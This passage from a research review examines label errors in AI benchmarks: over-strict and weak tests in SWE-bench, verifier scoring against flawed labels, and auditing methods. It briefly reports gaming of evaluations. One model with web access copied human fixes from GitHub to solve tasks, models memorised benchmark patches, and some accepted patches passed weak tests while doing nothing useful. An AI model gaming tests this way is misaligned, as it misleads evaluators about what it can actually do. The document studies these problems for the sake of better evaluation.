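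A task from the algebra library sympy tests behaviour that its issue doesn't mention. The issue is about a function that finds numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If p divides a exactly, x = 0 is a solution, but the function did not return it. The pull request fixed this and two other reported problems with the same function, and its tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fix the problem they were given and then fail the tests for the other two.

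### An estimate for all 500 tasks

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, searched the whole benchmark for over-strict tests. They gave two language models the issue and the tests for each task, and asked whether a competent developer could write a correct fix that failed the tests. Both models answered yes for 117 of the 500 tasks (23%). On a separate set of tasks, the pair flagged 89% of those that people had identified as over-strict and 4% of those known to be fine. These were fairly clear cases, so the pair may do worse on borderline ones.

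Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the tests for the flagged tasks. They reran 30 leading agents' patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests, and 1,331 of the 2,186 patches (61%) passed the looser tests.

Some of these patches are probably still wrong, because looser tests also let more bad patches through. When the model had to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed now passed. Most of those came from five tasks, and in four of them, the patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected fixed the reported case but missed a closely related one.

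Even so, the effect on a verifier's score could be large. The 30 agents made 15,000 attempts, and about 3,800 failed. If all 1,331 patches are correct, a perfect verifier would appear to have a false positive rate of about 35% on these attempts. If only half are correct, the apparent rate would still be about 18%.

### OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Pro

After the February review, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which adds human-written requirements to each issue. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reviews the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran the code and a researcher made the final judgment, finding 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI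 estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

Weak tests were the most common complaint for about 30 tasks (4.1% of the benchmark) in the agents' review and about 69 (9.4%) in the engineers' review. The agents may have found fewer weak tests because they investigated how models had failed, and weak tests produce few failures. The engineers were also more likely to report several faults in one task.

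*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) later repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%). Of the repairs, 223 changed only grading files, for example to stop the benchmark from running irrelevant tests, so the 480 tasks did not necessarily all have wrong labels. The main fault was an unstated requirement in 141 tasks and insufficient tests in 34. In one task with an unstated requirement, two agents named an application "Sample.app", as the instructions implied, but the test expected "Sample". In one task with insufficient tests, the model had to add a cache, but the tests covered only what happens when the cache fails, so a patch could pass with a save function that did nothing.

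### Why reviews of failed tasks mostly find false negative labels

If 95 of 100 patches for a task fail its tests, at most five of the labels can be false positives, but up to 95 can be false negatives. A review of tasks that models fail will therefore find mostly over-strict tests. Weak tests make a task easier to pass, so such tasks tend not to enter the review.

Zhang and colleagues measured both kinds of error in SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks built much like SWE-bench. They counted a test as over-strict only if it rejected an alternative fix that they had written and run. In their sample, 74% of the tasks that a small model never solved in eight attempts had such a test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Aggarwal and Hu found a similar pattern in SWE-bench Verified, where they flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the leading agents solved, but only 5% of those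 that at least 90% of the agents solved.

Wrong patches that pass the tests are spread much more evenly across difficulty levels. In the same study of SWE-Gym, 26% of 1,854 distinct passing patches were wrong, and the share ranged from 19% to 36% depending on difficulty. The team counted a patch as wrong only if two models judged it incorrect and a script showed that it broke something that had worked before. This rule misses patches that fix only part of the problem. It may also count some correct patches as wrong. When two people checked 15 of the patches counted as wrong, one agreed on 10 and the other on 12.

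### Accepted patches that are wrong

To find false positive labels, researchers have to start with patches that passed. Three studies did this for SWE-bench Verified.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) note that the benchmark runs only the test files that the pull request changed. They ran the rest of each project's tests on 877 accepted patches from three agents, and 68 (7.8%) failed.

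The team also had a language model write tests to reveal differences in behaviour between each patch and the human fix. The tests found differences in 260 of the 877 patches, but a difference is not always an error. The team inspected 77 of the 260 and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51. It estimated that about 11% of all accepted patches were wrong, counting every undecided patch as correct. If all the undecided patches were wrong, the share would be about 31%.

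In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) added tests written by a language model. One task concerns a function in the plotting library seaborn that fits a curve to data and must handle missing values in x and y. The original test had values missing from both at once. One accepted patch crashed when only x had missing values, and the new test caught it.

The new tests exposed 92 wrong patches among the 584 that had passed the original tests for 26 poorly tested tasks. The program that reads the test results also produced false positive labels because it misread some test names that ran over several lines. Correcting these errors exposed 79 patches that had wrongly been marked as passing.

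In the largest study, *SWE-ABS* (2026), Yu, Cao and colleagues used a model to write subtly broken versions of each human fix, and then wrote tests to catch them. These tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 accepted patches (19.8%) from 30 leading agents. *UTBoost*'s tests rejected only 105 of the same patches.

*SWE-ABS* inspected its new tests and revised those for 53 of the 500 tasks because they enforced details of the human fix. Excluding those 53 tasks, the new tests rejected 1,683 of the 11,041 patches, or about 15%.

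Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. In one Django task, a patch has to pass a database password to another program through a setting that accepts only text. The human fix converts the password to text, but 25 accepted patches did not, so they failed a new test that uses a numeric password. Those patches have a bug if a numeric password is a legitimate input; otherwise, the new test is as unfair as the ones OpenAI's engineers complained about.

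Software maintainers apply an even stricter standard. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions. Maintainers can reject a patch that works, for example because the code is hard to maintain, so the rejection rate measures false positive labels only if the labels are meant to cover code quality too.

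### Tests that give inconsistent results

In 2024, *Large Language Monkeys* found inconsistent tests in 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite tasks, or about 34 of 300. The study drew up to 250 patches per task, so an inconsistent test had many chances to pass a wrong patch, which could raise the best-of-N ceiling. However, the study's overall results were similar without the affected tasks.

The 11.3% figure applies to one benchmark as the team ran it in 2024, but similar faults persisted in SWE-bench Pro. Dan and colleagues removed 16 tasks because the benchmark required every test in a file to pass, so a correct patch could fail because of one unrelated or erratic test. On other tasks, the test software started up to 128 parallel processes and crashed before it ran any tests.

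### Labels that depend on which model wrote the patch

A model trained on the human fix may reproduce the unstated details that over-strict tests require. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI also got models from three companies, including its own, to reproduce details of some human fixes from memory.

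In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how often models remember a task's patch or tests. They showed models parts of each issue but none of the code, and human experts judged what the models could recall. Every model recalled specific details of the patch or tests for more than 18% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In another experiment, the team reworded the issues and renamed, rearranged and rewrote parts of the code without changing what it did. Pass rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, depending on the model, but did not fall on tasks newer than the models, which suggests that the changes had not simply made the tasks harder.

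A model can pass an over-strict test without remembering the fix. Aggarwal and Hu note that it may guess the missing detail or infer it from the surrounding code. It may also look up the answer. Dan and colleagues found that a model with internet access had copied human fixes from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. When they blocked the site, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

A remembered fix is usually correct, so its label is usually right. An equally good patch from a model that does not remember the fix may be labeled "incorrect", so the rate of false negative labels depends on which model wrote the patch. When Aggarwal and Hu loosened the tests, the 30 agents gained between 33 and 60 tasks each, although memory is only one possible reason why some gained more than others.

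Suppose models A and B each write 1,000 patches, of which 600 are correct. The tests reject every wrong patch but also reject 30 of A's correct patches and 150 of B's, because A has memorized more of the human fixes. Verifier V accepts 90% of correct patches and 10% of wrong ones from either model.

| Patches from | Labelled incorrect | Accepted by V | V's measured false positive rate | V's measured accuracy |
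|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 430 | 67 | 15.6% | 87.6% |
| B | 550 | 175 | 31.8% | 78.0% |

V's true accuracy is 90% on both models' patches, but it appears much lower on B's. A team that saw these scores might wrongly conclude that V had not learned to judge B's style of code.

Suppose verifier M is the same as V, except that it has also memorised the human fixes and rejects any patch that lacks the details the tests require. Over all 2,000 patches, M's true accuracy is only 81.9%, because it rejects 180 correct patches just for lacking those details. But its measured accuracy is 90.9%, compared with 82.8% for V, so the worse verifier ranks first.

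A verifier can even score higher by recognising who wrote an answer. If it accepts everything from A and rejects everything from B, its measured accuracy is 56%, although its true accuracy is 50%, no better than chance.

The rate of false positive labels also varies between agents. The new tests in *SWE-ABS* rejected about 21% of the top-ranked agent's accepted patches and about 16% of the second-ranked agent's, which put the second agent ahead.

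*Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning* (2025) tested its verifier on 1,340 patches from four agents' submissions to SWE-bench Verified and reported the results for each agent separately. Separate results can show that a verifier's score differs between agents, but not whether wrong labels caused the difference, because a verifier's true accuracy can also change with the source of the patches. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which several automatic patch checkers did worse on patches from a different repair tool. Comparing the agents only on tasks whose tests accept a range of correct fixes would help to distinguish a real weakness in the verifier from an error in the labels.

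## The same verifiers scored against weaker and stronger labels

Scoring the same verifiers against different labels shows most directly how much label quality matters. Several studies have done something close to this, using short Python exercises, olympiad maths and fact-checking.

### Adding tests to old exercises

HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are extended versions of two older sets of Python exercises. They add many test inputs, generated by a language model and by automatically mutating other inputs. The expected output for each new input is whatever the benchmark's reference solution returns. An added list of negative numbers, for example, would catch the program that starts its running maximum at zero. The extra tests can reject correct programs if the reference solution is wrong or a new input breaks the problem's rules.

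MBPP+ raises the average number of tests per problem from 3 to about 109, but it covers only 378 of MBPP's 974 problems.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests as the truth. They sampled at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem from a range of models, then ran the extended tests on the programs that passed the original ones. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that failed the extended tests.

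This pattern is partly arithmetic. The share of passing programs that are wrong is a false discovery proportion, so it is higher for a weaker model even if its mistakes are no harder to catch.

For some models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt. Because that share limits what resampling can achieve, no amount of sampling would have let these models match GPT-4o's accuracy. Most of the effect came from a subset of problems with poor tests.

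Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts a system should make if submitting a wrong program carries a penalty. The best number was often five or fewer, even when sampling was free. When the penalty for a wrong program was larger than the reward for a correct one, the best choice for a weak model could be to make no attempt.

None of this would have been visible if the original tests had also supplied the labels. Every program that passed would have been labelled correct, so the tests would have appeared to have perfect precision, and more sampling would always have looked better.

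The extended tests are imperfect too. Any bugs they miss would make the real gap larger, as the paper notes, but any correct programs they reject would make it smaller. Wrongly rejected programs are a concern for MBPP, where the inspection mentioned earlier found that only about half of the programs rejected by the extended tests were wrong.

### Reward models and generated tests

Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people and left open what would happen with tests written by language models. Ficek and colleagues studied model-written tests a few months later. They built two verifier benchmarks, HE-R from the original HumanEval tests and HE-R+ from the extended tests, and scored 15 verifiers on both.

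Eleven of the verifiers were language models that wrote ten tests per problem and ranked the candidate programs by the share of those tests each passed. The other four were reward models, which read a program and score it directly. The table shows how often each of five verifiers ranked the best program first, with partial credit for ties.

| Verifier | Method | HE-R (about 10 tests) | HE-R+ (764 tests) |
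|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Writes tests | 90.9% | 83.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Writes tests | 89.0% | 79.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Writes tests | 85.7% | 74.9% |
| Nemotron4-340B-Reward | Reward model | 82.9% | 76.2% |
| AceCodeRM-32B | Reward model | 80.5% | 77.4% |

Nemotron4-340B-Reward scores below Qwen2.5-32B on HE-R but above it on HE-R+. This reversal is weak evidence by itself because there are only 164 problems, so the first gap is about five problems and the second about two. Qwen2.5-32B is also better at ordering all the candidates on both sets. Its rank correlation with the labels falls from 0.90 on HE-R to 0.79 on HE-R+, while Nemotron4-340B-Reward's falls from 0.72 to 0.67.

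The broader pattern is more convincing. Between HE-R and HE-R+, the 11 models that write tests lose 7.8 points on average, and the four reward models lose 4.4. The same two verifiers also change places on MBPP by a much wider margin, with the reward model going from 12.3 points behind to 6.3 points ahead, although the two MBPP sets contain different problems.

The two HumanEval sets differ in their candidate programs as well as their labels, so comparing them can't establish that weak labels inflated the generated tests' scores. Ficek and colleagues selected programs whose scores were spread out, so changing the tests changed which programs they selected. HE-R also has two to five candidates per problem, while HE-R+ has five, which makes guessing correctly slightly harder on HE-R+. Weak labels may still have inflated the scores, because ten generated tests are likely to miss the same bugs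 as ten official ones.

The top candidate in both sets is the benchmark's reference solution, and every other candidate fails at least one official test, so the label for the best program is probably right in both. But the wrong programs are harder to catch in HE-R+. In HE-R, a wrong program fails at least one of about ten ordinary tests, and ten generated tests will often catch it too. In HE-R+, it may fail only on unusual inputs. If the generated tests miss those inputs, the wrong program ties with the reference solution and the verifier loses credit.

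The results for the worst program also suggest that the choice of candidates mattered. On average, the reward models ranked the worst program last 21% of the time on HE-R, about the same as guessing, and 57% of the time on HE-R+. All 11 models that write tests did worse at this task on HE-R+ than on HE-R. More accurate labels alone are unlikely to raise the reward models' scores so much while lowering those of the test-writing models.

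The labels also record the share of tests a program passes, which is not the same as correctness. Suppose the task is to decide whether a number is prime. A program that always returns false will pass most of the tests if most of the numbers are not prime. A program that uses the right method but returns the text "yes" or "no" instead of true or false will fail all of them. Ranking the second program higher is arguably better, but a verifier that does so loses points.

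These results show that the strength of the tests can affect which kind of verifier looks better, but they don't show how much of the change comes from wrong labels. To measure that, researchers would have to label one fixed set of programs with both test suites.

The study partly answers the question about model-written tests. On HE-R+, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 78.4% with five generated tests to 91.6% with 25, while two smaller models gained much less. Models also wrote worse tests when the prompt included a solution that might be wrong, because they tended to follow it. A verifier that reads a candidate solution before writing its tests may therefore miss that candidate's bugs.

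### Two graders for the same answers

For maths answers, the label can change with the grader even if the answer key stays the same. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, revised Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems, and set aside 247 that a grader could not fairly mark, such as those that ask for a proof. They then collected five models' answers to the remaining 4,181 problems and graded them twice, once with Omni-Judge, a model that Omni-MATH's creators had trained for this purpose, and once with GPT-5 mini.

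Gemini 3 Pro ranked first when GPT-5 mini did the grading, but not when Omni-Judge did. The graders differed most on the hardest quarter of the problems, where Omni-Judge scored one model 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did and another about 4 points higher, changing the gap between the two models by about 16 points.

Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 cases in which the graders disagreed about an answer from GPT-5, to find out which grader was wrong. In 14 cases, the problem or its reference answer was flawed. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the remaining cases, mostly because it misjudged whether two expressions were equivalent. In one case, it rejected an answer that differed from the reference only in how far a fraction was simplified.

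Omni-Judge's 96.4% error rate applies only to answers on which the graders disagreed. They agreed on 92% of GPT-5's answers, and nobody checked those. If the sample is typical, Omni-Judge mislabelled about 280 of the 4,181 answers, or 6.7%, so a perfect verifier scored against its labels would get at most about 93%.

GPT-5's overall accuracy was nearly the same under both graders, so Omni-Judge probably accepted wrong answers about as often as it rejected correct ones. These errors can cancel out in a model's total score, but a verifier loses a point for disagreeing with either kind of wrong label. A grader that seems adequate for ranking models may therefore be a poor source of labels for verifiers.

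A better verifier can't correct a wrong reference answer. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n such that mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer lists only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3), but (9, 2) also works, because 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave a general condition that covers every solution. GPT-5 mini followed its instructions to trust the reference and marked GPT-5's answer wrong, while Omni-Judge marked it correct for bad reasons.

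Both graders also misgraded responses to problems the team had set aside. Some of these problems ask for an estimate and award points for closeness. GPT-5 gave one estimate worth 18.44 points out of 20, and the grader marked it wrong because it did not equal the exact value. In 28 other cases, GPT-5 correctly responded that it could not solve the problem because a figure was missing. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 responses wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong.

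### When a good verifier disagrees with the label

As verifiers improve, a growing share of their apparent errors may be errors in the labels. In *AutoVerifier*, Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026) tested a verifier on four benchmarks that involve comparing a candidate answer with a reference answer, including both test sets by Yan and colleagues. The verifier disagreed with about 7% of the labels. The researchers examined 80 of these disagreements by hand, 20 from each benchmark, and found that the verifier was wrong in 27. The other 53 involved a probable error in the label or reference, an ambiguous reference, or a question with several valid answers.

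The people who made these judgements had also built the verifier, so they may have been inclined to side with it. As precautions, the person judging a case could not see which rules the verifier had used, and another member of the team reviewed each decision. Not all of the 53 cases are wrong labels, because the label on an ambiguous question may be one of several reasonable choices.

Even so, the uncertainty in the labels is much larger than the differences between the best verifiers. If two-thirds of all disagreements were of this kind, 4% to 5% of all labels would be wrong or debatable. *AutoVerifier* beat the best earlier verifier by 0.10 to 0.53 percentage points on each benchmark. On Yan and colleagues' balanced set of 2,000 candidates, it led by 0.15 points, or three candidates.

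Zhao and colleagues' verifier learns rules from cases where an earlier version disagreed with human labels. It has to judge, for instance, whether 1 + 3.14 is acceptable when the reference answer is 1 + π. Annotators might accept it in an applied problem but reject it in one that asks for an exact value. Some of the improvement in the verifier's score may therefore come from learning what annotators usually accept, rather than from getting better at maths. That is useful if the verifier's users have the same standards.

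The harder test set by Yan and colleagues is especially likely to contain debatable cases, because they ran five models as verifiers and kept the candidates on which the models split three to two. People then labelled these candidates, some of which were hard to judge and others of which probably had no clearly correct label. Strong verifiers still agree with most of the labels. *AutoVerifier* scored 92.4% on a version with 978 candidates, compared with less than 73% for the best models in the original study. Such a high score would be very unlikely if the labels were mostly arbitrary.

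Another benchmark, also called *VerifyBench*, uses experts to label answers to 3,989 science and maths questions. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report agreement scores of 0.88 to 0.92 between the experts. The experts therefore applied similar standards, but the reference answers could still be wrong. All the labelled answers came from one model, QwQ-32B, so the benchmark can't show whether the labels would be equally reliable for another model's answers.

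### Correcting labels for fact-checking

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, came closest to a direct comparison because they scored the same verifiers before and after correcting a set of labels. The task was to decide whether a document supports a statement. The team drew 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and had four language models judge them. A language model then used three checks to screen the reasoning behind each verdict that contradicted the human label, and people inspected the 344 examples that remained.

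The annotators found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of the 1,749) and 159 ambiguous examples (9.1%). In the other 68 cases, the language models were wrong. One ambiguous example depends on whether the reader knows that "United" and "the Red Devils" are names for the same football club. The annotators found the task difficult and agreed on only 52.4% of the inspected examples in the first round.

The team corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples. The table shows the five verifiers that scored highest on the original labels. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, where F1 combines precision with the share of cases found.

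| Verifier | Original labels | Corrected set | Ambiguous examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) | 11.1 |

MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell from second place to fifth. It had done well on the original set partly because it matched the human label on ambiguous examples more often than the other verifiers. Every verifier scored low on those examples because the team classed an example as ambiguous only if a language model had made a good case against its label.

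The same selection process may have been unfair to MiniCheck. Seo and colleagues could correct a label only if at least one of four general-purpose language models had disagreed with it, so mistakes that all four models shared with the human annotators stayed in the data. They left those four models out of the ranking for this reason, but some closely related models remained, including o1, which comes from the same company as two of the four. General-purpose models probably gained more from the corrections than a differently trained verifier would have.

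The share of examples with problems, 16%, may be higher or lower than the error rate of the 14 benchmarks because the team had already filtered the examples. It had removed about 42% of them because a language model judged the statement ambiguous or impossible to verify, and had then balanced the two labels.

Earlier work on the same kind of data assumed that the labels were right. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) found that automatic fact-checkers are inconsistent in how they misjudge the factual accuracy of different systems. Godbole and Jia acknowledged that wrong or ambiguous human labels could have affected their results. Their data came from LLM-AggreFact, which also supplied 11 of the 14 datasets in Seo and colleagues' study, so some of the inconsistency may come from the labels.

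### Benchmarks for judges and reward models

Many benchmarks for judges and reward models ask the verifier to pick the best of two or more responses, and the label records the preferred one. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* examined four such benchmarks using answers from 114 models. If a label is right, stronger models should agree with it more often than weaker ones, so the audit flagged items where stronger models agreed less often.

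| Benchmark | Subset with the lowest share flagged | Subset with the highest share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | Coding, 3% | Knowledge, 14% |
| RewardBench | Reasoning, under 1% | Chat, 13% |
| RewardBench 2 | Safety, 7% | Precise instructions, 21% |
| RM-Bench | Maths, 1% | Hard chat, 32% |

These percentages are not error rates. The audit used GPT-5.4 to check labels across these and three other benchmarks, and found that 81% of the flagged items and about 3% of the unflagged items were mislabelled or had no clear best response. Because there were about 20 times as many unflagged items, they probably contained around 550 faulty ones, compared with about 700 among the flagged items. GPT-5.4 may also share some mistakes with the other strong models whose answers produced the flags.

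The highest error rates came from labels that followed a mechanical rule. In the hard chat part of RM-Bench, the "better" response is correct but very short, and the "worse" one is detailed but contains a deliberately inserted error. If the error is minor, the detailed response may still be more useful. Other wrong labels came from automatic judges. For example, on a question about business etiquette in Japan, the response labelled as best claims that women are expected to take the lead in meetings, while a rejected response gives sensible advice about punctuality and formal titles.

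The reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which ranks high on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, chose the labelled response on 78% of the flagged preference items, compared with 38% for other models. If 10% of a benchmark's items were flagged, this difference alone would raise its score by four points relative to theirs. The model may have seen the benchmark's data in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to benchmarks of this kind. The audit could not determine which, because the training data is not public. In either case, the model gains points by repeating label errors, as can also happen with the shared blind spots described earlier.

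The number of errors an audit finds can also depend heavily on who judges the labels. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) flagged 450 of the 8,552 pairs in the test portion of HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences between chatbot responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 191 of the labels wrong. At least two of three models agreed that 118 were wrong, and all three agreed on only 38. The models differed mainly in the confidence they required to call a label wrong. An error rate for preference data is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the standard used to judge the labels.

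There seem to be no comparable audits of ProcessBench, which tests whether a verifier can find the first wrong step in a maths solution. Its labels concern individual steps, so error rates for final-answer or preference labels would be a poor substitute.

### Which rankings change

Similar verifiers mostly kept the same order when the labels or tests improved. On the two HumanEval sets, the same two verifiers came first and second and the same two came last. Among the 11 models that write tests, the rank correlation between the two sets was 0.93. It fell to 0.86 when the four reward models were included, largely because AceCodeRM-32B rose from eleventh place to fifth. In the fact-checking study, the eight general-purpose models kept the same order, and ranks changed only because MiniCheck fell.

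This fits the earlier point that wrong labels have little effect on the gap between verifiers that rarely disagree. The same wrong label may affect the scores of a reward model and a set of generated tests quite differently, so comparisons between different kinds of verifier are less reliable. Researchers often care most about these comparisons.

Weak labels did not favour the same kind of verifier in each study. Reward models improved relative to other verifiers with the stronger HumanEval tests, while MiniCheck, also a specially trained verifier, did worse relative to others when people corrected the fact-checking labels. Scores also moved in different directions. In the fact-checking study every verifier gained between 8 and 13 points, because the team corrected or removed examples on which language models had disagreed with the label. On HumanEval every verifier lost points, probably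 because the stronger tests brought in wrong programs that were harder to detect. A fall in scores on a stricter benchmark therefore does not show that the old labels were wrong, nor does a rise after cleaning prove that the new ones are right.

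## Finding and repairing wrong labels

Rechecking every label by hand takes too much work for most benchmarks, so repairs usually start with a search for the labels most likely to be wrong. The easiest search uses only a record of which models' answers matched the key.

### Suspicious response patterns

Like the audit of judge benchmarks described earlier, this kind of search looks for items on which stronger models match the key less often than weaker ones. In this invented example, six models answer six questions, and 1 means the answer matched the key.

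| Model | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Correlation with total | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.71 | none | |

The three models that match the key on Q5 are the three that do worst on the other questions. This can happen when the key contains a mistake that weaker models also make. For example, in an MMLU question about what a parsimonious statistical model is, the answer marked correct is "includes too many variables", which is the opposite of the truth.

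Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use three statistics to find such questions. The first is the correlation in the bottom row, the second is the question's average correlation with the other questions, and the third compares its links to the other questions with what chance would produce. They prove that none of these should be negative if a model's total score captures everything the benchmark can reveal about the model's ability.

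They used the average correlation to pick 50 questions from each of nine benchmarks, and reviewers checked them. On the benchmark where this worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) were faulty. On GSM8K, the reviewer found 16 faulty questions that the MIT revision had missed. In a separate test on 997 GSM8K questions, 88 of which that revision had marked as faulty, the statistics flagged different questions, and no single statistic flagged all 88.

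Precision figures like these have to be compared with the share of questions that are faulty. By the count given earlier, picking GSM8K questions on HELM at random would already give a precision of about 30%.

The statistics can also flag sound questions. If a benchmark mixes two skills, and models that are good at one tend to be bad at the other, a sound question on the rarer skill can correlate negatively with the total score. The method also needs a varied group of models, because similarly trained models make similar mistakes. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Even then, if every model gives the same wrong answer as the key, the question will look easy rather than faulty.

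### Questions that every model fails

Q6 has no correlation because every model got the same result on it. A different screen finds such questions by listing those that all models fail.

*Hard or Mislabeled?*, published in November 2026, measured how well such screens find wrong labels in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. People have relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images twice, so the study could apply any screen and count the wrong labels among the images it selected. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

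| Screen | Images selected | Wrong labels among them | Share of all wrong labels found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 11.1% | 100% |
| One classifier fails | about 25% | 28% | about 60% |
| All 66 classifiers fail | 3.8% | 61% | about 20% |

A stricter screen wastes less of the reviewers' time but misses more errors. The unanimous screen of MMLU described earlier involved the same trade-off.

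Builders of hard benchmarks who keep only the items that models fail collect many label errors, and few of the remaining items may be the kind they want. Among the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, 26% had a correct label but showed several objects. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which is what these builders want.

People can remove many of these errors before release. ImageNet-A also consists of images that a classifier failed, but its builders had annotators select clear pictures of single objects. In a later sample, one annotator judged 10% of its labels wrong, about the same as for ImageNet as a whole. (The ImageNet-A screen also let the classifier choose among only 200 of the 1,000 classes, which by itself makes a screen collect fewer errors.)

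### Audits by models and people

Response patterns can show that an item is suspicious, but not what is wrong with it. In a model-assisted audit, a language model reads the problem, the answer key or tests, and sometimes past attempts. It then describes any fault it finds, and a person decides whether the fault is real.

*Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* (2026) introduced Task Verification Bench to measure how well models find faults in benchmark tasks. Its test cases are faults that benchmark developers later acknowledged in updates, and the auditing agent sees only the original version. An agent based on GPT-5.4 identified the actual fault in about 35% to 60% of cases across SWE-bench and two sets of tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Counting every flag on a faulty task as a success, even when the agent gave the wrong reason, overstated detection by up to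 54 percentage points.

An auditor's reason for flagging a task determines the repair. In the pylint task, the tests import a function by a name that the issue never gives. If an auditor flags the task because the issue doesn't describe the layout of the diagrams, a maintainer might add that description and leave the import failure in place.

Other audits have had broadly similar success. Tu, Wang and colleagues (*Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, 2026) had five models audit 50 bioinformatics tasks and compared the models' findings with 24 faults that experts had corrected. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, 2026) compared an auditor's findings with 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 had fixed. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (*Benchmarks as Software*, 2026) describe the workflow behind many of those fixes, which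 led to version 2.1.

| Audit | Known faults or faulty tasks found | Flags or findings that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues, best single model | 13 of 24 (54%) | 39% |
| Tu and colleagues, all five models | 20 of 24 (83%) | not reported |
| Wang and colleagues | 14 of 21 (67%) | 58% |
| Buchanan and colleagues | 20 of 28 (71%) | 57% |

The last column understates precision if the human experts missed some real faults. In one bioinformatics task, the reference solution drops two samples that the instructions don't mention. All five models flagged this, but the experts didn't correct it. The experts also made at least one unnecessary change, requiring a decimal answer although the grader already accepted percentages.

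Buchanan and colleagues' figures may be too high because their auditor helped choose the repairs it was scored against. They ran a better test on 34 randomly chosen tasks from another collection, where people reviewed every task, including those the auditor had passed. The auditor flagged 14 tasks, and reviewers confirmed faults in 12 of them. The faults it missed included a wrong reference answer, a question with two plausible answers and a grader that gave inconsistent results.

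Truong and colleagues report 98% precision on the first 100 GSM8K questions for an auditor that also reads sample answers. That can't be its precision, because only 30 of those questions were faulty, so even one false alarm would lower it to 97% or less. The figure probably means that the auditor classified 98 of the 100 questions correctly.

When the answers are programs, researchers can often confirm a grading fault by running code instead of relying on anyone's opinion. In *Veritas*, Zhang and colleagues wrote solutions to check suspected faults and ran them against the official tests. In the DeepSWE benchmark, the tests for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to the reference patch even with one block of changes removed. In another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, they confirmed by running code that the graders for 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one.

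### Confident learning and ensembles

A model's confidence can help reviewers decide which labels to check first. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* used confident learning, which starts with the probability that a model gives to each possible label for an item it was not trained on.

Suppose the model gives "correct" an average probability of 0.8 among the candidate answers labelled correct. A candidate labelled incorrect is flagged if the model gives "correct" a probability of at least 0.8. Using the average as the threshold compensates for a model that is generally too confident or too cautious. Crowd workers found that about half of the flagged labels in that study's test sets were wrong.

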